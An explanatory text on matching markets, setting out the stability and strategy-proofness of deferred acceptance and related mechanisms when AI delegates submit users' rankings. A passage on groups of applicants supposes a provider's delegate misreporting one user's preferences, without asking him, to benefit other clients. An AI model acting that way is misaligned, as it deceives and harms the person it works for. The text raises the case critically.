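# Stability and strategy-proofness in matching markets where AI delegates submit users' preferences

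## What a matching mechanism does with submitted preferences

A matching mechanism is a fixed procedure that assigns people to places using ranked lists. School districts use such procedures to place children in public schools, and a clearinghouse in the United States uses one to assign new doctors to hospitals. The lists and the rules about who has priority at each place determine who gets the popular places, rather than prices. Economists mainly look for two guarantees, stability and strategy-proofness. An assignment is stable if, roughly, no applicant and school would both do better with each other than with what they got. A procedure is strategy-proof if no applicant can get a better place by submitting a false ranking.

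Both guarantees come from models in which applicants write their own lists. Suppose instead that a parent asks an AI system to fill in the school form. She mentions that the journey should be short, that her daughter plays the cello, and that a cousin was unhappy at one of the schools. The system turns this into a ranking and submits it. The parent is the *user*, whose family's assignment is at stake and whose preferences count as the true ones. The AI system that decides what ranking to submit is the *delegate*, and the ranking it submits is the *report*. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, treat this as a case of agency, the economists' term for one party acting on behalf of another. They see markets emerging in which delegates built on large language models deal with one another for their users.

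The ranking a delegate submits can differ from the user's true preferences for two reasons. The delegate may not know what the user wants, because it misread the user or was never told. Or it may know and still submit a different ranking, because it misunderstands the mechanism's rules or expects a tactical ranking to get the user into a better school. Whether such tactics can ever work depends on the mechanism.

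### Preferences, priorities and stability

Each applicant $i$ has a *preference* order over the schools and the option of no school, written $\varnothing$. The expression $s \succ_i t$ means that $i$ prefers $s$ to $t$, and $s \succsim_i t$ means that $i$ prefers $s$ to $t$ or that they are the same school. The basic model has no ties. Each school $s$ has a *priority* order over applicants, and $i \succ_s j$ means that $i$ comes before $j$ at $s$.

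A school's priorities need not reflect its preferences, even though both are rankings of students. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (2003) point out in *School Choice* that state and local laws often set the priorities. Children who have a sibling at the school or live within walking distance rank higher, and a lottery usually breaks ties. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez therefore treat schools as goods that students consume, and count only the students' welfare.

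A *matching* $\mu$ assigns each applicant to one school or none, and assigns no school more applicants than it has seats. The school that applicant $i$ receives is $\mu(i)$. If a school $s$ has a single seat, $\mu(s)$ is the applicant who gets it.

The following market has three applicants and three schools with one seat each. All three applicants prefer any school to none, and every school is willing to admit any of them.

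| Applicant | True preferences | School | Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A, B, C | A | Ana, Ben, Cy |
| Ben | A, B, C | B | Ben, Cy, Ana |
| Cy | B, C, A | C | Cy, Ana, Ben |

An applicant and a school form a *blocking pair* when both prefer each other to what the matching gave them, taking the school's priorities as its preferences. In symbols, $(i,s)$ blocks $\mu$ if

$$s \succ_i \mu(i) \quad \text{and} \quad i \succ_s \mu(s).$$

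A school ranks an empty seat below any applicant it would accept. At a school with several seats, $i$ only has to outrank one of the applicants it admitted. A matching is *stable* if it has no blocking pair and no participant who would rather be unmatched. For applicants, the second condition is $\mu(i) \succsim_i \varnothing$.

The term "stability" comes from *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 2013), which first appeared in 1962 and began the modern theory of matching. The paper considers colleges that choose their own students. If a blocking pair exists, the applicant can ask for a transfer and the college will agree, letting someone else go to stay within its quota. A public school that has to follow a priority order has less room for such side deals, so the case for stability there rests more on fairness. An applicant in a blocking pair has what the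 school-choice literature calls justified envy, since a seat she wanted went to someone with a weaker claim to it. *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2023) adds that in some countries she might be able to sue.

A matching $\mu$ is *efficient for applicants* if no other matching makes at least one applicant better off and none worse off. Formally, there is no matching $\mu'$ with $\mu'(i) \succsim_i \mu(i)$ for every applicant $i$ and $\mu'(i) \succ_i \mu(i)$ for at least one. This definition does not depend on school priorities.

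Strategy-proofness is a property of the mechanism, and it needs a symbol for reports. Write $\hat{\succ}_i$ for the ranking that reaches the mechanism on behalf of $i$, $\hat{\succ}_{-i}$ for everyone else's reports, and $\varphi$ for the mechanism itself. Then $\varphi$ is *strategy-proof* for applicants if, for every applicant $i$, every true preference $\succ_i$, every alternative report $\hat{\succ}_i$ and every set of reports by the others,

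$$\varphi(\succ_i, \hat{\succ}_{-i})(i) \;\succsim_i\; \varphi(\hat{\succ}_i, \hat{\succ}_{-i})(i).$$

The left side is the school that $i$ gets from a true report, the right side is the school that $i$ gets from some other report, and the two are compared using $i$'s true preference. The condition has to hold whatever the others submit, so an applicant does not need to guess what they will submit. Che, Grenet and He (2025) explain in *Allocating Students to Schools* that designers care so much about this condition because a school system cannot observe what families want, and so cannot deliver a stable or an efficient matching unless families have a reason to reveal their preferences.

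### Deferred acceptance

Gale and Shapley's own procedure is *deferred acceptance* (DA). Every applicant applies to the first school on her list. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the others. Rejected applicants apply to the next school on their lists, and each school compares the newcomers with those it already holds, which may mean dropping someone. When no rejections remain, the provisional places become final. With true reports from Ana, Ben and Cy, the procedure takes three rounds:

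1. Ana and Ben apply to A, and Cy applies to B. School A holds Ana and rejects Ben. School B holds Cy.
2. Ben applies to B. He has higher priority there than Cy, so B holds Ben and rejects Cy.
3. Cy applies to C, which has no other applicant and holds him.

Ana gets A, Ben gets B and Cy gets C. Ben would rather have A, but Ana outranks him there. Cy would rather have B, but Ben outranks him there. The matching is therefore stable. It is also the only stable matching in this market, because each of the other five ways to fill the three seats contains a blocking pair.

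The same reasoning works in any market. If an applicant prefers some school to the one she ends up with, she must have applied there earlier and been rejected in favor of applicants with higher priority. After that, the school replaces the applicants it holds only with higher-ranked ones, so she cannot outrank anyone who has a seat there at the end. The procedure must stop because no applicant applies to the same school twice. Gale and Shapley also proved that every applicant does at least as well under DA as under any other stable matching. They went through the rejections one by one and showed that a school never rejects an applicant who could have a place there in a stable matching.

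DA is also strategy-proof for applicants, though this is harder to prove than stability. Sönmez sets out the stronger result that no other mechanism is both stable and strategy-proof for applicants, so a district that insists on both properties must use DA.

DA does not always give an efficient matching. It does in the market above, but it would not if Ana's true ranking were B, A, C and everything else stayed the same. Ana and Cy would then apply to B while Ben applied to A. School B keeps Cy and rejects Ana. Ana goes to A and displaces Ben, Ben goes to B and displaces Cy, and Cy ends up at C. The matching is the same as before, but Ana and Ben now each prefer the other's school. A swap would help both and leave Cy where he is, but the result would be unstable, because Cy outranks Ana at B and would form a blocking pair with that school. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez give a similar example,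 which they credit to Alvin Roth. The loss can be noticeable in practice. According to a figure that Hoshino and colleagues cite, about 5% of students in New York City's version of DA could have had a school they ranked higher.

### Immediate acceptance

*Immediate acceptance*, also known as the Boston mechanism, differs from DA only in that a school's acceptances are final in the round it makes them. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez found variants of it in Boston, Minneapolis, Seattle and Lee County, Florida. Boston later replaced it with DA.

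When this mechanism runs on the original market with true reports, Ana takes A and Cy takes B in the first round, both permanently, and A rejects Ben. In the second round Ben is considered for his second choice, B. He has the highest priority there, but the seat is already taken, so he gets C in the third round.

Ben and school B form a blocking pair because he prefers B to C and has higher priority at B than Cy. Ben lost the seat at B because his report ranked A first. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, in *The Boston Public School Match*, describe this as the basic risk for families, since a child who misses her first choice may find her later choices already filled by children who ranked them first. Ben would have got the seat at B if his report had ranked B first, so the mechanism is not strategy-proof.

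In its favour, the matching is efficient for applicants. Ana and Cy have their first choices, and Ben could get a better place only if one of them got a worse one. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez warn against reading much into this. Immediate acceptance gives an efficient matching for the rankings that families submit, but it pushes many of them to submit false rankings, so the matching is unlikely to be efficient for their true preferences.

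### Trading cycles, serial dictatorship and adjusted deferred acceptance

*Top trading cycles* (TTC) lets applicants trade their priorities. Each applicant points to her favourite remaining school, and each school points to the remaining applicant with the highest priority. Because the number of participants is finite, the arrows must form at least one loop. Each applicant in a loop takes a seat at the school she points to and leaves, and the process repeats with the remaining applicants and seats. In the original market, Ana and A point to each other, then Ben and B, then Cy and C, so TTC gives the same matching as DA. If Ana prefers B, the loop runs from Ana to B to Ben to A and back to Ana. She and Ben get their first choices, but Cy, who outranks Ana at B, forms a blocking pair with it. TTC is efficient. It is also strategy-proof, because the schools an applicant prefers to her own fill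 up before she leaves, and her report cannot change the loops that took those seats. TTC has rarely been used. *Minimizing Justified Envy in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroglu, Che and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Recovery School District in New Orleans became the first to adopt a mechanism based on TTC in 2012 and switched to DA after a year. Che and colleagues suggest that TTC is hard to explain to parents, who may also object when a child with lower priority gets a seat ahead of their own.

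*Serial dictatorship* is the simplest of the five. Applicants choose in turn from what is left, and in *random serial dictatorship* (RSD) a lottery sets the order. Universities use RSD to allocate dormitory rooms. It is strategy-proof because an applicant can do no better than take her favourite among the remaining places. Once the lottery has fixed the order, the result is also efficient. Its drawback for schools is that it ignores differences in their priorities. Of the six possible orders for Ana, Ben and Cy, only Ana then Ben then Cy leads to the stable matching. If every school had the same priority order, TTC would reduce to a serial dictatorship in that order.

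Kesten proposed *efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* (EADA) in 2010 to recover efficiency lost under DA. In the market where Ana prefers B, Cy holds the seat at B for a while, causes Ana's rejection, and then loses the seat to Ben anyway. Kesten calls an applicant in Cy's position an interrupter. EADA sets aside Cy's priority at B and runs DA again, which gives Ana B, Ben A and Cy C. In the original design, Cy must first consent. *Justifiable Priority Violations* (2026) cites a proof that consent neither harms nor benefits the applicant who gives it. Other versions waive the priority unless the applicant objects, or waive it without asking.

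A simplified form of EADA uses a different procedure, which *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) presents as easier to describe and follow. It runs DA, finalizes the places of applicants at schools that never rejected anyone, removes those applicants and schools, and repeats. In the example, only C has rejected nobody, so Cy's place there becomes final, and the next run of DA places Ana at B and Ben at A. EADA is not strategy-proof, but it has a weaker property that Hoshino and colleagues call regret-free truth-telling. An applicant who knows only the outcome, and not the others' preferences, can never be certain that a false report would have served her better.

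The table shows which properties each mechanism guarantees. The entries for stability and efficiency assume that participants report their true preferences. "No" means that the property fails in some markets, though it may hold in others.

| Mechanism | Stable | Efficient for applicants | Strategy-proof for applicants | Ana, Ben and Cy receive (original market, true reports) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
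| Deferred acceptance | Yes | No | Yes | A, B, C |
| Immediate acceptance | No | Yes | No | A, C, B |
| Top trading cycles | No | Yes | Yes | A, B, C |
| Serial dictatorship | No | Yes, for a given order | Yes | Depends on the order |
| EADA | No | Yes, with full consent | No | A, B, C |

No row of the table has three unqualified yeses, and no other design could have them either. Sönmez states the theorem that rules this out, which he proved with Michel Balinski. With at least three applicants and two schools, and priorities that can differ between schools, no mechanism can both avoid justified envy and be efficient in every case.

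### Reports and true preferences

Whether a pair blocks a matching depends on applicants' true preferences, $\succ_i$, but the mechanism receives only the submitted preferences, $\hat{\succ}_i$, from them. The two are the same when people write their own lists truthfully, but they can differ when a delegate submits the list.

Suppose that Ben's delegate submits A, C, B instead of his true ranking A, B, C, and that the reports for Ana and Cy are true. Under DA, Ana and Ben apply to A, Cy applies to B, and A rejects Ben. Ben then applies to C, which holds him, so the final matching places Ana at A, Ben at C and Cy at B. An official who checks this matching against the submitted lists will find no blocking pair, because Ben has the best school open to him according to his submitted list. Under his true preferences, however, he and school B form a blocking pair. Immediate acceptance produced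 the same matching from true reports, but here the instability comes from the delegate's report rather than the mechanism's rules. Cy gets his first choice at Ben's expense, although Cy's own delegate reported truthfully.

Suppose instead that Ben's report is true and Cy's delegate makes the same kind of mistake, swapping his top two schools and submitting C, B, A. Cy applies to C first, Ben moves from A to B without displacing anyone, and all three get the same schools they would have gotten if every report were true.

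Researchers use two measures of how far reports differ from true preferences. The *truth-telling rate* is the share of participants whose whole report matches their true ranking. The *ranking error* of a report, also called the normalized Kendall distance, is the share of pairs of schools that it puts in the wrong order. Ben's and Cy's false reports score the same on both measures, because in each case two of the three reports are true and the false one puts one pair out of three in the wrong order. However, only Ben's makes the matching unstable. A high truth-telling rate or a small ranking error is therefore indirect evidence about stability, and a direct test has to compare the final matching with the users' true preferences.

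The list A, C, B also doesn't show which link failed. Perhaps Ben praised C's sports ground and the delegate wrongly inferred that he preferred C to B. Or perhaps the delegate knew that B was his second choice but moved it down because it wrongly believed he had no chance there. The matching is the same either way, but a delegate that misunderstood Ben needs to ask him better questions, while one that misjudged his chances needs to understand how DA works. Strategy-proofness helps only with the misjudgment, because it guarantees that a delegate that knows Ben's preferences can't get him a better school by misreporting them.

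## Theory: who can gain by misreporting under deferred acceptance

Under DA, strategy-proofness applies only to the proposing side of the market, which in school choice means the applicants. It guarantees that Ben's delegate cannot get him a better match by misreporting his preferences on its own, but it does not rule out gains from several applicants' delegates coordinating their reports. It also assumes that the form has room for every school an applicant would accept.

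Theorists first worked out these limits for participants who know the rules and reason without mistakes. A different model is needed for participants who make mistakes or strategize badly. A mechanism is strategy-proof for one side if reporting true preferences is a *dominant strategy* for everyone on that side.

### The proposing side

Dubins and Freedman (1981) and Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved that reporting true preferences is a dominant strategy for the side that proposes. The intuition is that a rejection only sends an applicant on to her next choice. Trying A first doesn't hurt Ben's chances at B, because B compares applicants by priority, regardless of when they applied.

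The intuition is not quite a proof, because an application can set off a chain of rejections that comes back to the applicant who started it. Suppose Dee and Eli rank the schools A, B, C and Fay ranks them B, A, C. School A's priorities are Fay, Dee, Eli, and school B's are Eli, Dee, Fay. When Dee applies to A, she displaces Eli. Eli then displaces Fay at B, and Fay displaces Dee at A. Dee applies to B next, but Eli is already there and outranks her, so she ends up at C.

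Going to B first, while only Fay was there, would not have helped Dee. Fay would have moved to A and displaced Eli, and Eli would have moved to B and displaced Dee, who would have ended up at C anyway. By the theorem, misreporting in this way never gets an applicant a better match in any market.

An applicant's delegate therefore needs only its user's preferences. Obvious strategy-proofness addresses the separate question of whether the delegate can recognize that it needs nothing else.

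### Why no stable mechanism protects both sides

A public school whose priorities are set by law has nothing to misreport, but a hospital that hires doctors can misreport because it writes its own ranking of candidates. *The Economics of Matching* also shows that, in markets like the hospital's, no procedure can always produce a stable matching and give everyone on both sides a reason to report truthfully. A market with two applicants and two hospitals, each with one job, is enough to prove this.

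| Applicant | True preferences | Hospital | True preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A | 2, 1 |
| 2 | B, A | B | 1, 2 |

Everyone would rather have either partner than none. One of the two stable matchings gives both applicants their first choice (1 with A, 2 with B), and the other gives both hospitals theirs (1 with B, 2 with A). Each is stable because everyone on one side already has the partner they want most, so no applicant and hospital would both prefer each other to their current partners. A stable mechanism has to pick one of these two matchings.

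Suppose the mechanism picks the applicants' favourite stable matching. Hospital A can then report that it would accept only applicant 2, which rules out a match with applicant 1. A's job also cannot stay empty in a stable matching. If B hired 1, applicant 2 would have no job and would form a blocking pair with A. If B hired 2 or nobody, applicant 1 would have no job and would form a blocking pair with B. The only stable matching left is 1 with B and 2 with A. Every stable mechanism must choose it, so A gets its first choice instead of its second by misreporting.

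Suppose instead that the mechanism picks the hospitals' favourite stable matching. Applicant 1 can then get her first choice instead of her second by listing only A. No stable matching leaves her without a job. If she had no job and A had applicant 2, B would be empty, and applicant 2, who prefers B, would form a blocking pair with it. If she had no job and A had nobody, she and A would form one. The only stable matching is therefore 1 with A and 2 with B.

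In each case someone gains by misreporting, which proves the theorem for this market. The theorem also holds for larger markets, because any of them could contain these four participants alongside others who list only one another.

When applicants propose, deferred acceptance makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy for them, but hospitals can sometimes gain by misreporting. If hospitals propose instead, applicants can sometimes gain by misreporting, and hospitals with several places to fill may still gain too. Roth (1985) showed that no stable procedure makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy for colleges, which, like hospitals, can have many places to fill.

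### Truncation

Hospital A's false report listed only applicant 2, its true first choice. Roth and Peranson (1999), in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, call this a *truncation*, a list that follows the true ranking from the top but ends early. A ranking-error measure based only on pairs in the submitted list would give A's report a perfect score.

Truncation, which means cutting names from the end of a preference list, is the main manipulation available to the side that receives proposals. When applicants propose and each hospital has one job, a hospital that can gain from any false report can gain as much from a truncation. The hospitals that can gain are those that would have hired someone else if hospitals had proposed. Each can do no better than to hire that person, and it can do so by ending its list immediately after that person's name. Roth and Peranson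 state these results for applicants in a market where hospitals propose, but the two sides are interchangeable when every hospital has one job.

The gain comes from a chain of rejections. Applicant 1 applies to A, and A refuses her. She then applies to B, which prefers her to applicant 2 and drops him. Applicant 2 then applies to A, which prefers him to applicant 1.

To rely on this chain, a delegate for A must know that applicant 1 has B on her list, that B prefers her to applicant 2, and that applicant 2 has A on his list. If applicant 2 would in fact rather be unemployed than work at A, B still drops him, but he has nowhere else to apply. Hospital A has then turned away a willing candidate and ends up with nobody.

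Larger markets can have much longer chains, and the delegate would have to predict every link. Cutting too few names from the list does no harm, because it leaves the result unchanged or captures part of the gain, but cutting one too many leaves the participant unmatched. Roth and Peranson (1997), in *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*, warned applicants to American residency programs of this risk, and added that even an applicant who could gain would not generally have the information to know it.

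Employers with several places have more ways to gain by misreporting. Kojima and Pathak (2009), in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, give an example with two colleges and five students. College X has three places and ranks the students 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. College Y has one place and ranks them 3, 2, 1, 4, 5. Student 1 prefers Y and the others prefer X. With true reports, X admits 2, 3 and 4. If X strikes only student 3 from its list, she goes to Y and displaces student 1, who goes to X. College X then has 1, 2 and 4, which it prefers to 2, 3 and 4. Truncation could not achieve this, because a list short enough to exclude 3 also excludes 4 and leaves a place empty.

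Kojima and Pathak call this a *dropping strategy*. They prove that a college can do at least as well by dropping names as by any other false report, including one that understates how many places it has. In the example, College X has 975 possible reports, but a delegate looking for the best one needs to check only 32.

### When employers also use delegates

When both sides use delegates under applicant-proposing DA, better forecasts of other people's reports can therefore help a hospital's delegate, but they don't help an applicant's delegate that already has her true preferences. The more information the hospital's delegate has about the other lists, the more safely it can truncate the hospital's own.

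Theory gives a fairly clear picture of where this could lead if hospitals had full information. Bailey and Tovey study strategic participants who are "minimally dishonest", a standard assumption in voting theory that rules out pointless lies. They show that when one side proposes, every equilibrium gives the matching that is best for the *other* side. (An equilibrium is a set of reports from which nobody can gain by changing their own.) In the two-by-two market, both hospitals therefore get their first choice even though applicants propose. The applicants lose the advantage that proposing was supposed to give them, but a search for blocking pairs would find none, because the matching is still stable under everyone's true preferences.

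A few strategic hospitals may be enough. *The Influence of One Strategic Agent on the Core of Stable Matchings* (2018) offers an informal argument that, with full information, the number needed is on the order of $\log n$ in a market with $n$ participants on each side, which would be about seven with 1,000 on each side. Honest hospitals can benefit too. When hospital A truncated its list, hospital B, which reported honestly, also got its first choice. *Sisterhood in the Gale-Shapley Matching Algorithm* proves more generally that if no lying member of the receiving side ends up worse off, no honest member does either. But for every hospital that gains by lying, at least one applicant loses.

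Hospitals could also coordinate their misreports. *Coalitional Permutation Manipulations in the Gale-Shapley Algorithm* (2015) describes an efficient method for finding joint misreports by a group of universities. Each university only has to move one applicant higher on its list, the resulting matching is stable under the true preferences, and the misreports form an equilibrium within the group. The computation is therefore little obstacle, and applicants are protected mainly because universities usually don't know enough about the other lists.

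### Groups of applicants

Dubins and Freedman's theorem also covers groups on the proposing side, so no group of applicants can misreport and all end up strictly better off. But it doesn't rule out misreports that help some members and leave the others no worse off. Huang (2006), in *Cheating by Men in the Gale-Shapley Stable Matching Algorithm*, worked out exactly when such misreports are possible.

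In the earlier market, Ana prefers B to A, and Cy's application to B stops her and Ben from getting each other's places. Suppose Cy, whose true ranking is B, C, A, reports C, B, A. He still gets C, but his lie helps Ana and Ben, who now get B and A respectively.

In Huang's terms, Ana and Ben form the *cabal* and Cy is their *accomplice*. A cabal is a ring of applicants who each prefer the next one's place to their own. An accomplice is an applicant whose proposals to the cabal's schools would break up the exchange, so he moves any such school below the one where he will end up anyway. Huang proves that this leaves nobody on the proposing side worse off, and that it is the only way for a group to help some applicants without hurting any of the liars. In an example with five people on each side, two men lie and two others move from their third choice to their first.

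Accomplices have little reason to take part. Huang shows that a group cannot solve this by choosing its lies at random so that every liar has some chance of gaining and no risk of losing, because every such scheme needs at least one accomplice who can never be in a cabal. *Farsighted Collusion in Stable Marriage Problem* adds that Huang's scheme sometimes enlists more accomplices than it needs, and that some of them would do better to refuse, since they could then join the exchange themselves. Huang also assumes that the group knows everyone's preferences. The scheme therefore has little practical relevance for families filling in forms at home.

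A company that ran the delegates of Ana, Ben and Cy could do this more easily, because it would have all three rankings and would not need to persuade Cy. If it wanted to satisfy as many users as possible, having Cy's delegate put C first would look like an improvement that left no one worse off. After all, EADA gives the same matching when Cy agrees to waive his priority.

But nobody consulted Cy in this example. He and B form a blocking pair under the true preferences, and his own delegate created it. Every successful scheme leaves its accomplices with justified envy, because Huang defines an accomplice as someone who wants a place in the exchange and outranks the person who gets it.

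Cy also bears the risk that the forecast is wrong. If Ana had put C first, a true report would have given Cy his first choice, B, while the false one would still have sent him to C. A delegate acting for Cy alone has no reason to take that risk. A shared provider would choose which of its users gain and which bear the risk, and Cy could not tell this from his result.

A provider that served both sides of a job market could also misreport one client's preferences to help a client on the other side. *Partners in Crime* (Bendlin and Hosseini, 2019) studies cases in which a proposer misreports to benefit a member of the receiving side. In the two-by-two market, applicant 1's delegate could put B ahead of A. Applicant 1 would then get the job at B instead of her first choice, applicant 2 would move to A, and hospital A would get its first choice without misreporting. *Two for One & One for All*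 (2022) extends two-sided manipulation to coalitions and finds that the best joint strategies can still be computed efficiently.

### Why the gains are usually small in large markets

These results show that gains are possible, but not how often they occur. The best early evidence comes from the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which places more than 20,000 applicants a year in American residency programs. In the mid-1990s, student groups complained that its algorithm, in which programs did most of the proposing, favoured the programs. The NRMP asked Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson to design an applicant-proposing alternative, and they ran both algorithms on the lists from five past matches. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 applicants would have received a different place.

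They then estimated how many participants could have gained by truncating their lists. Testing each list separately would have taken too much computing, so they cut every list on one side just above the place that participant had received. They restored the lists of those who did not benefit and repeated the process until the numbers stopped changing. Some of the remaining participants may have benefited only from other people's truncations, so the results are upper limits on how many could have gained by truncating their own lists.

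| Year | Applicants, former algorithm | Applicants, applicant-proposing | Programs, former algorithm | Programs, applicant-proposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 12 | 0 | 15 | 27 |
| 1993 | 22 | 0 | 12 | 28 |
| 1994 | 13 | 2 | 15 | 27 |
| 1995 | 16 | 2 | 23 | 36 |
| 1996 | 11 | 9 | 14 | 18 |

As the theory predicts, applicants have more opportunities to gain by misreporting when programs propose, and programs have more when applicants propose. The last two columns cover between 3,000 and 4,000 programs, so even 36 is about 1%, and a closer look at 1995 reduced that figure to 22. A few applicants could gain even under the applicant-proposing version because the NRMP is more complicated than the basic model. For example, couples look for two jobs near each other, and the theorem that protects applicants does not hold when preferences are linked in this way.

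This evidence comes only from submitted lists, which participants might already have manipulated to their full advantage. Roth and Peranson therefore also simulated markets in which they knew the true preferences. With more than 10,000 applicants, each ranking 15 programs at random, fewer than 0.1% got different places from the two versions of DA. With about 100 applicants who each ranked 10 programs, the figure was about 2%. When every applicant could rank every program, the share rose above 90% in a market of 1,000. Short lists kept the gains small, and Roth and Peranson attribute the short lists to the cost of interviews.

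In *Marriage, Honesty, and Stability*, Immorlica and Mahdian (2003) proved that the pattern holds in general for markets in which each employer has one job. In their model, each applicant ranks a fixed number $k$ of employers, drawn at random from any distribution of popularity, and employers can have any preferences over all the applicants. Only participants who have different partners in different stable matchings can gain by misreporting, and their expected share goes to zero as the market grows.

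If all employers are equally popular, the expected *number* of employers with more than one possible partner is at most

$$e^{k+1} + k^2,$$

however large the market is. For $k=3$ this is about 64. For $k=15$ it is nearly nine million, far more than the number of jobs in the NRMP. The theorem explains why the share must eventually shrink, but the simulations are the better guide to how small it is in a market of realistic size.

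Kojima and Pathak extended the result to employers with several places, and to lies about capacity as well as preferences. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The length of applicants' lists stays fixed as the market grows.
- There is an upper limit on how many places any one employer has.
- The number of applicants grows no faster than in proportion to the number of employers.
- Every employer finds every applicant acceptable.

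Under these conditions, the expected share of employers that could gain by misreporting when all others are truthful goes to zero as the market grows. In a large market, a rejected applicant will probably apply next to one of the many employers with a vacancy, which ends the chain of rejections before it brings a new applicant to the employer that started it.

Even if only a small share of employers can gain by misreporting, that share can include the employers that matter most. Kojima and Pathak show this by placing the two-by-two market above inside a market of any size. Each of two popular colleges has a one-third chance of being any given student's first choice. A particular student ranks these two colleges in a given order at the top of her list with probability $\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{6}$. The chance that both relevant students have the rankings that let a college gain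 is $\frac{1}{6}\times\frac{1}{6}=\frac{1}{36}$, however many other colleges join. The example also refutes Immorlica and Mahdian's claim that universal truth-telling is always close to an equilibrium in large markets. Kojima and Pathak recover that conclusion under a further condition, which holds if popularity is not too concentrated in a few colleges.

Delegates could weaken some of these assumptions. If they made applications and interviews much easier, applicants could rank many more employers, and the protection that comes from short lists would shrink, though it might not vanish. Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno (2013) find in *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets* that few participants have several stable partners when one side has even one more member than the other, whereas the simulations that reached 90% used equal numbers. Coordination is harder to dismiss, because the large-market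 results only cover what one participant could gain while everyone else tells the truth, not what a provider could gain by changing hundreds of reports at once.

### Forms with a limited number of choices

Haeringer and Klijn (2009) point out in *Constrained school choice* that real school systems usually limit how many schools students can list, which stops them from listing every school they would accept. Under such a limit, DA and TTC are no longer strategy-proof.

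Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cy have their original preferences but may each list only one school. If all three list their true first choice, Ana gets A, Cy gets B, and Ben gets nothing. Ben would have got B by listing it, because he has the highest priority there. With only one school per list, DA is identical to immediate acceptance and so loses its advantage over it. The matching is also unstable, because Ben and B prefer each other to their assignments. Higher caps cause the same problem for anyone who would accept more schools than the form allows. Haeringer and Klijn find that equilibrium play under a cap guarantees a stable matching only if priorities meet fairly strict conditions.

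Even when the form limits how many schools an applicant can list, she can do no better than to put the schools she lists in her true order. Consider another applicant who finds only those schools acceptable. The form has room for all of them, so ordinary strategy-proofness applies to her. The two applicants have the same preferences over every outcome that reordering the list could produce, so the first can't gain by reordering it either. An applicant who finds no more schools acceptable than the form allows can't gain from any misreport.

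For everyone else, the hard part is deciding which schools to leave out. A delegate that lists only famous schools may leave its user with no place, and one that is too cautious may miss a better school that would have admitted its user. To choose well, it has to estimate the user's chances at each school, which depend on what other people submit. A fee can have a similar effect to a cap. In the 1990s the NRMP charged applicants extra for listing more than 15 programs, and Roth and Peranson thought this might deter some from submitting longer lists. The large-market theorems do not cover such omissions, because they assume that an applicant's short list is her full true preferences. If she has left off programs she would have accepted, her list is already strategic, and she may be worse off if she misjudged her chances.

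## Theory: markets that mix sincere, sophisticated and partly sophisticated participants

An applicant under DA needs only to report her true ranking if the form has room for every acceptable school. Under immediate acceptance, her result also depends on how well she and her rivals strategize. A *sincere* participant reports true preferences under any mechanism. A *sophisticated* participant knows the rules and plays a best response to the other reports. A *semi-sophisticated* participant strategizes with a simplified or mistaken model of the rules or of the other participants.

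### How sincere applicants lose priority

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) models immediate acceptance with both sincere and sophisticated students. Everyone in the model knows all preferences and priorities. Sincere students submit their true rankings, and the sophisticated students' reports form an equilibrium.

By their theorem, the equilibrium outcomes of immediate acceptance are exactly the stable matchings under a rewritten priority order at each school. The top group at each school contains all sophisticated students and the sincere students who rank that school first. Sincere students who rank it second come next, then those who rank it third, and so on. The original priorities decide the order within each group.

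Suppose Ben is sincere, Ana and Cy are sophisticated, and all three have their original preferences. Ben ranks B second, so he drops from first to last in B's priority order, which becomes Cy, Ana, Ben. Priorities don't change at A, which Ben ranks first, or at C, where he was already last. The only stable matching under the new priorities gives Ana A, Cy B and Ben C. If Ben is also sophisticated, the priorities don't change, and the only equilibrium outcome is the original stable matching, in which he gets B. He secures it by ranking B first. Cy loses to him there in the first round and gets C in the second.

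This is because a sophisticated student can always move a school to the top of her list. If she preferred a school that had admitted someone below her in the rewritten order, she could rank it first and take the seat, so the reports would not be an equilibrium. A sincere student never makes that move, so at any school she does not rank first, her priority matters only relative to other sincere students who rank it in the same position.

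Even if Cy were sincere, he would take B from a sincere Ben, because B is Cy's true first choice. Some sincere students therefore do better under immediate acceptance than under DA, at the expense of other sincere students. Pathak and Sönmez prove that the best equilibrium under immediate acceptance gives each sophisticated student a school at least as good as the one she would get under DA. Worse equilibria can exist, but in their simulations of markets with data from Boston, the choice of equilibrium affected less than one student on average.

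They use this result to explain why the leader of a group of about 180 Boston parents spoke against replacing the mechanism. The group met regularly to discuss tactics, such as ranking an undersubscribed school first, and its members stood to lose their advantage. They also had little reason to share their methods widely, because when a sincere student becomes sophisticated, that student may gain but no already sophisticated student does. According to Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues, the harm to families who did not strategize was a critical argument in Boston's decision to switch. Under immediate acceptance, a delegate that faithfully submits its user's ranking makes that user a sincere participant.

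### The case for immediate acceptance

When everyone is sincere, immediate acceptance is efficient for applicants and DA often is not. Ortega (2026), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Immediate and Deferred Acceptance*, calculated the size of this advantage in a market where $n$ students rank $n$ one-seat schools at random. A student who gets her fifth choice has made five applications, so the average rank is the total number of applications divided by $n$. Under DA, applications continue until every school has received one. This is the coupon collector's problem, in which finding all $n$ kinds of coupon takes about $n \log n$ random draws. DA therefore takes about $n \log n$ applications, and the average student gets roughly her $\log n$-th choice.

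Ortega proves that the average rank under immediate acceptance grows at the same rate as under DA, so their ratio approaches one, though slowly. In simulations with 10,000 students, the average rank was 8.44 under immediate acceptance and 9.74 under DA. Immediate acceptance therefore has a real advantage in a market the size of a large city, but only if students report truthfully, and the mechanism gives many of them a reason not to.

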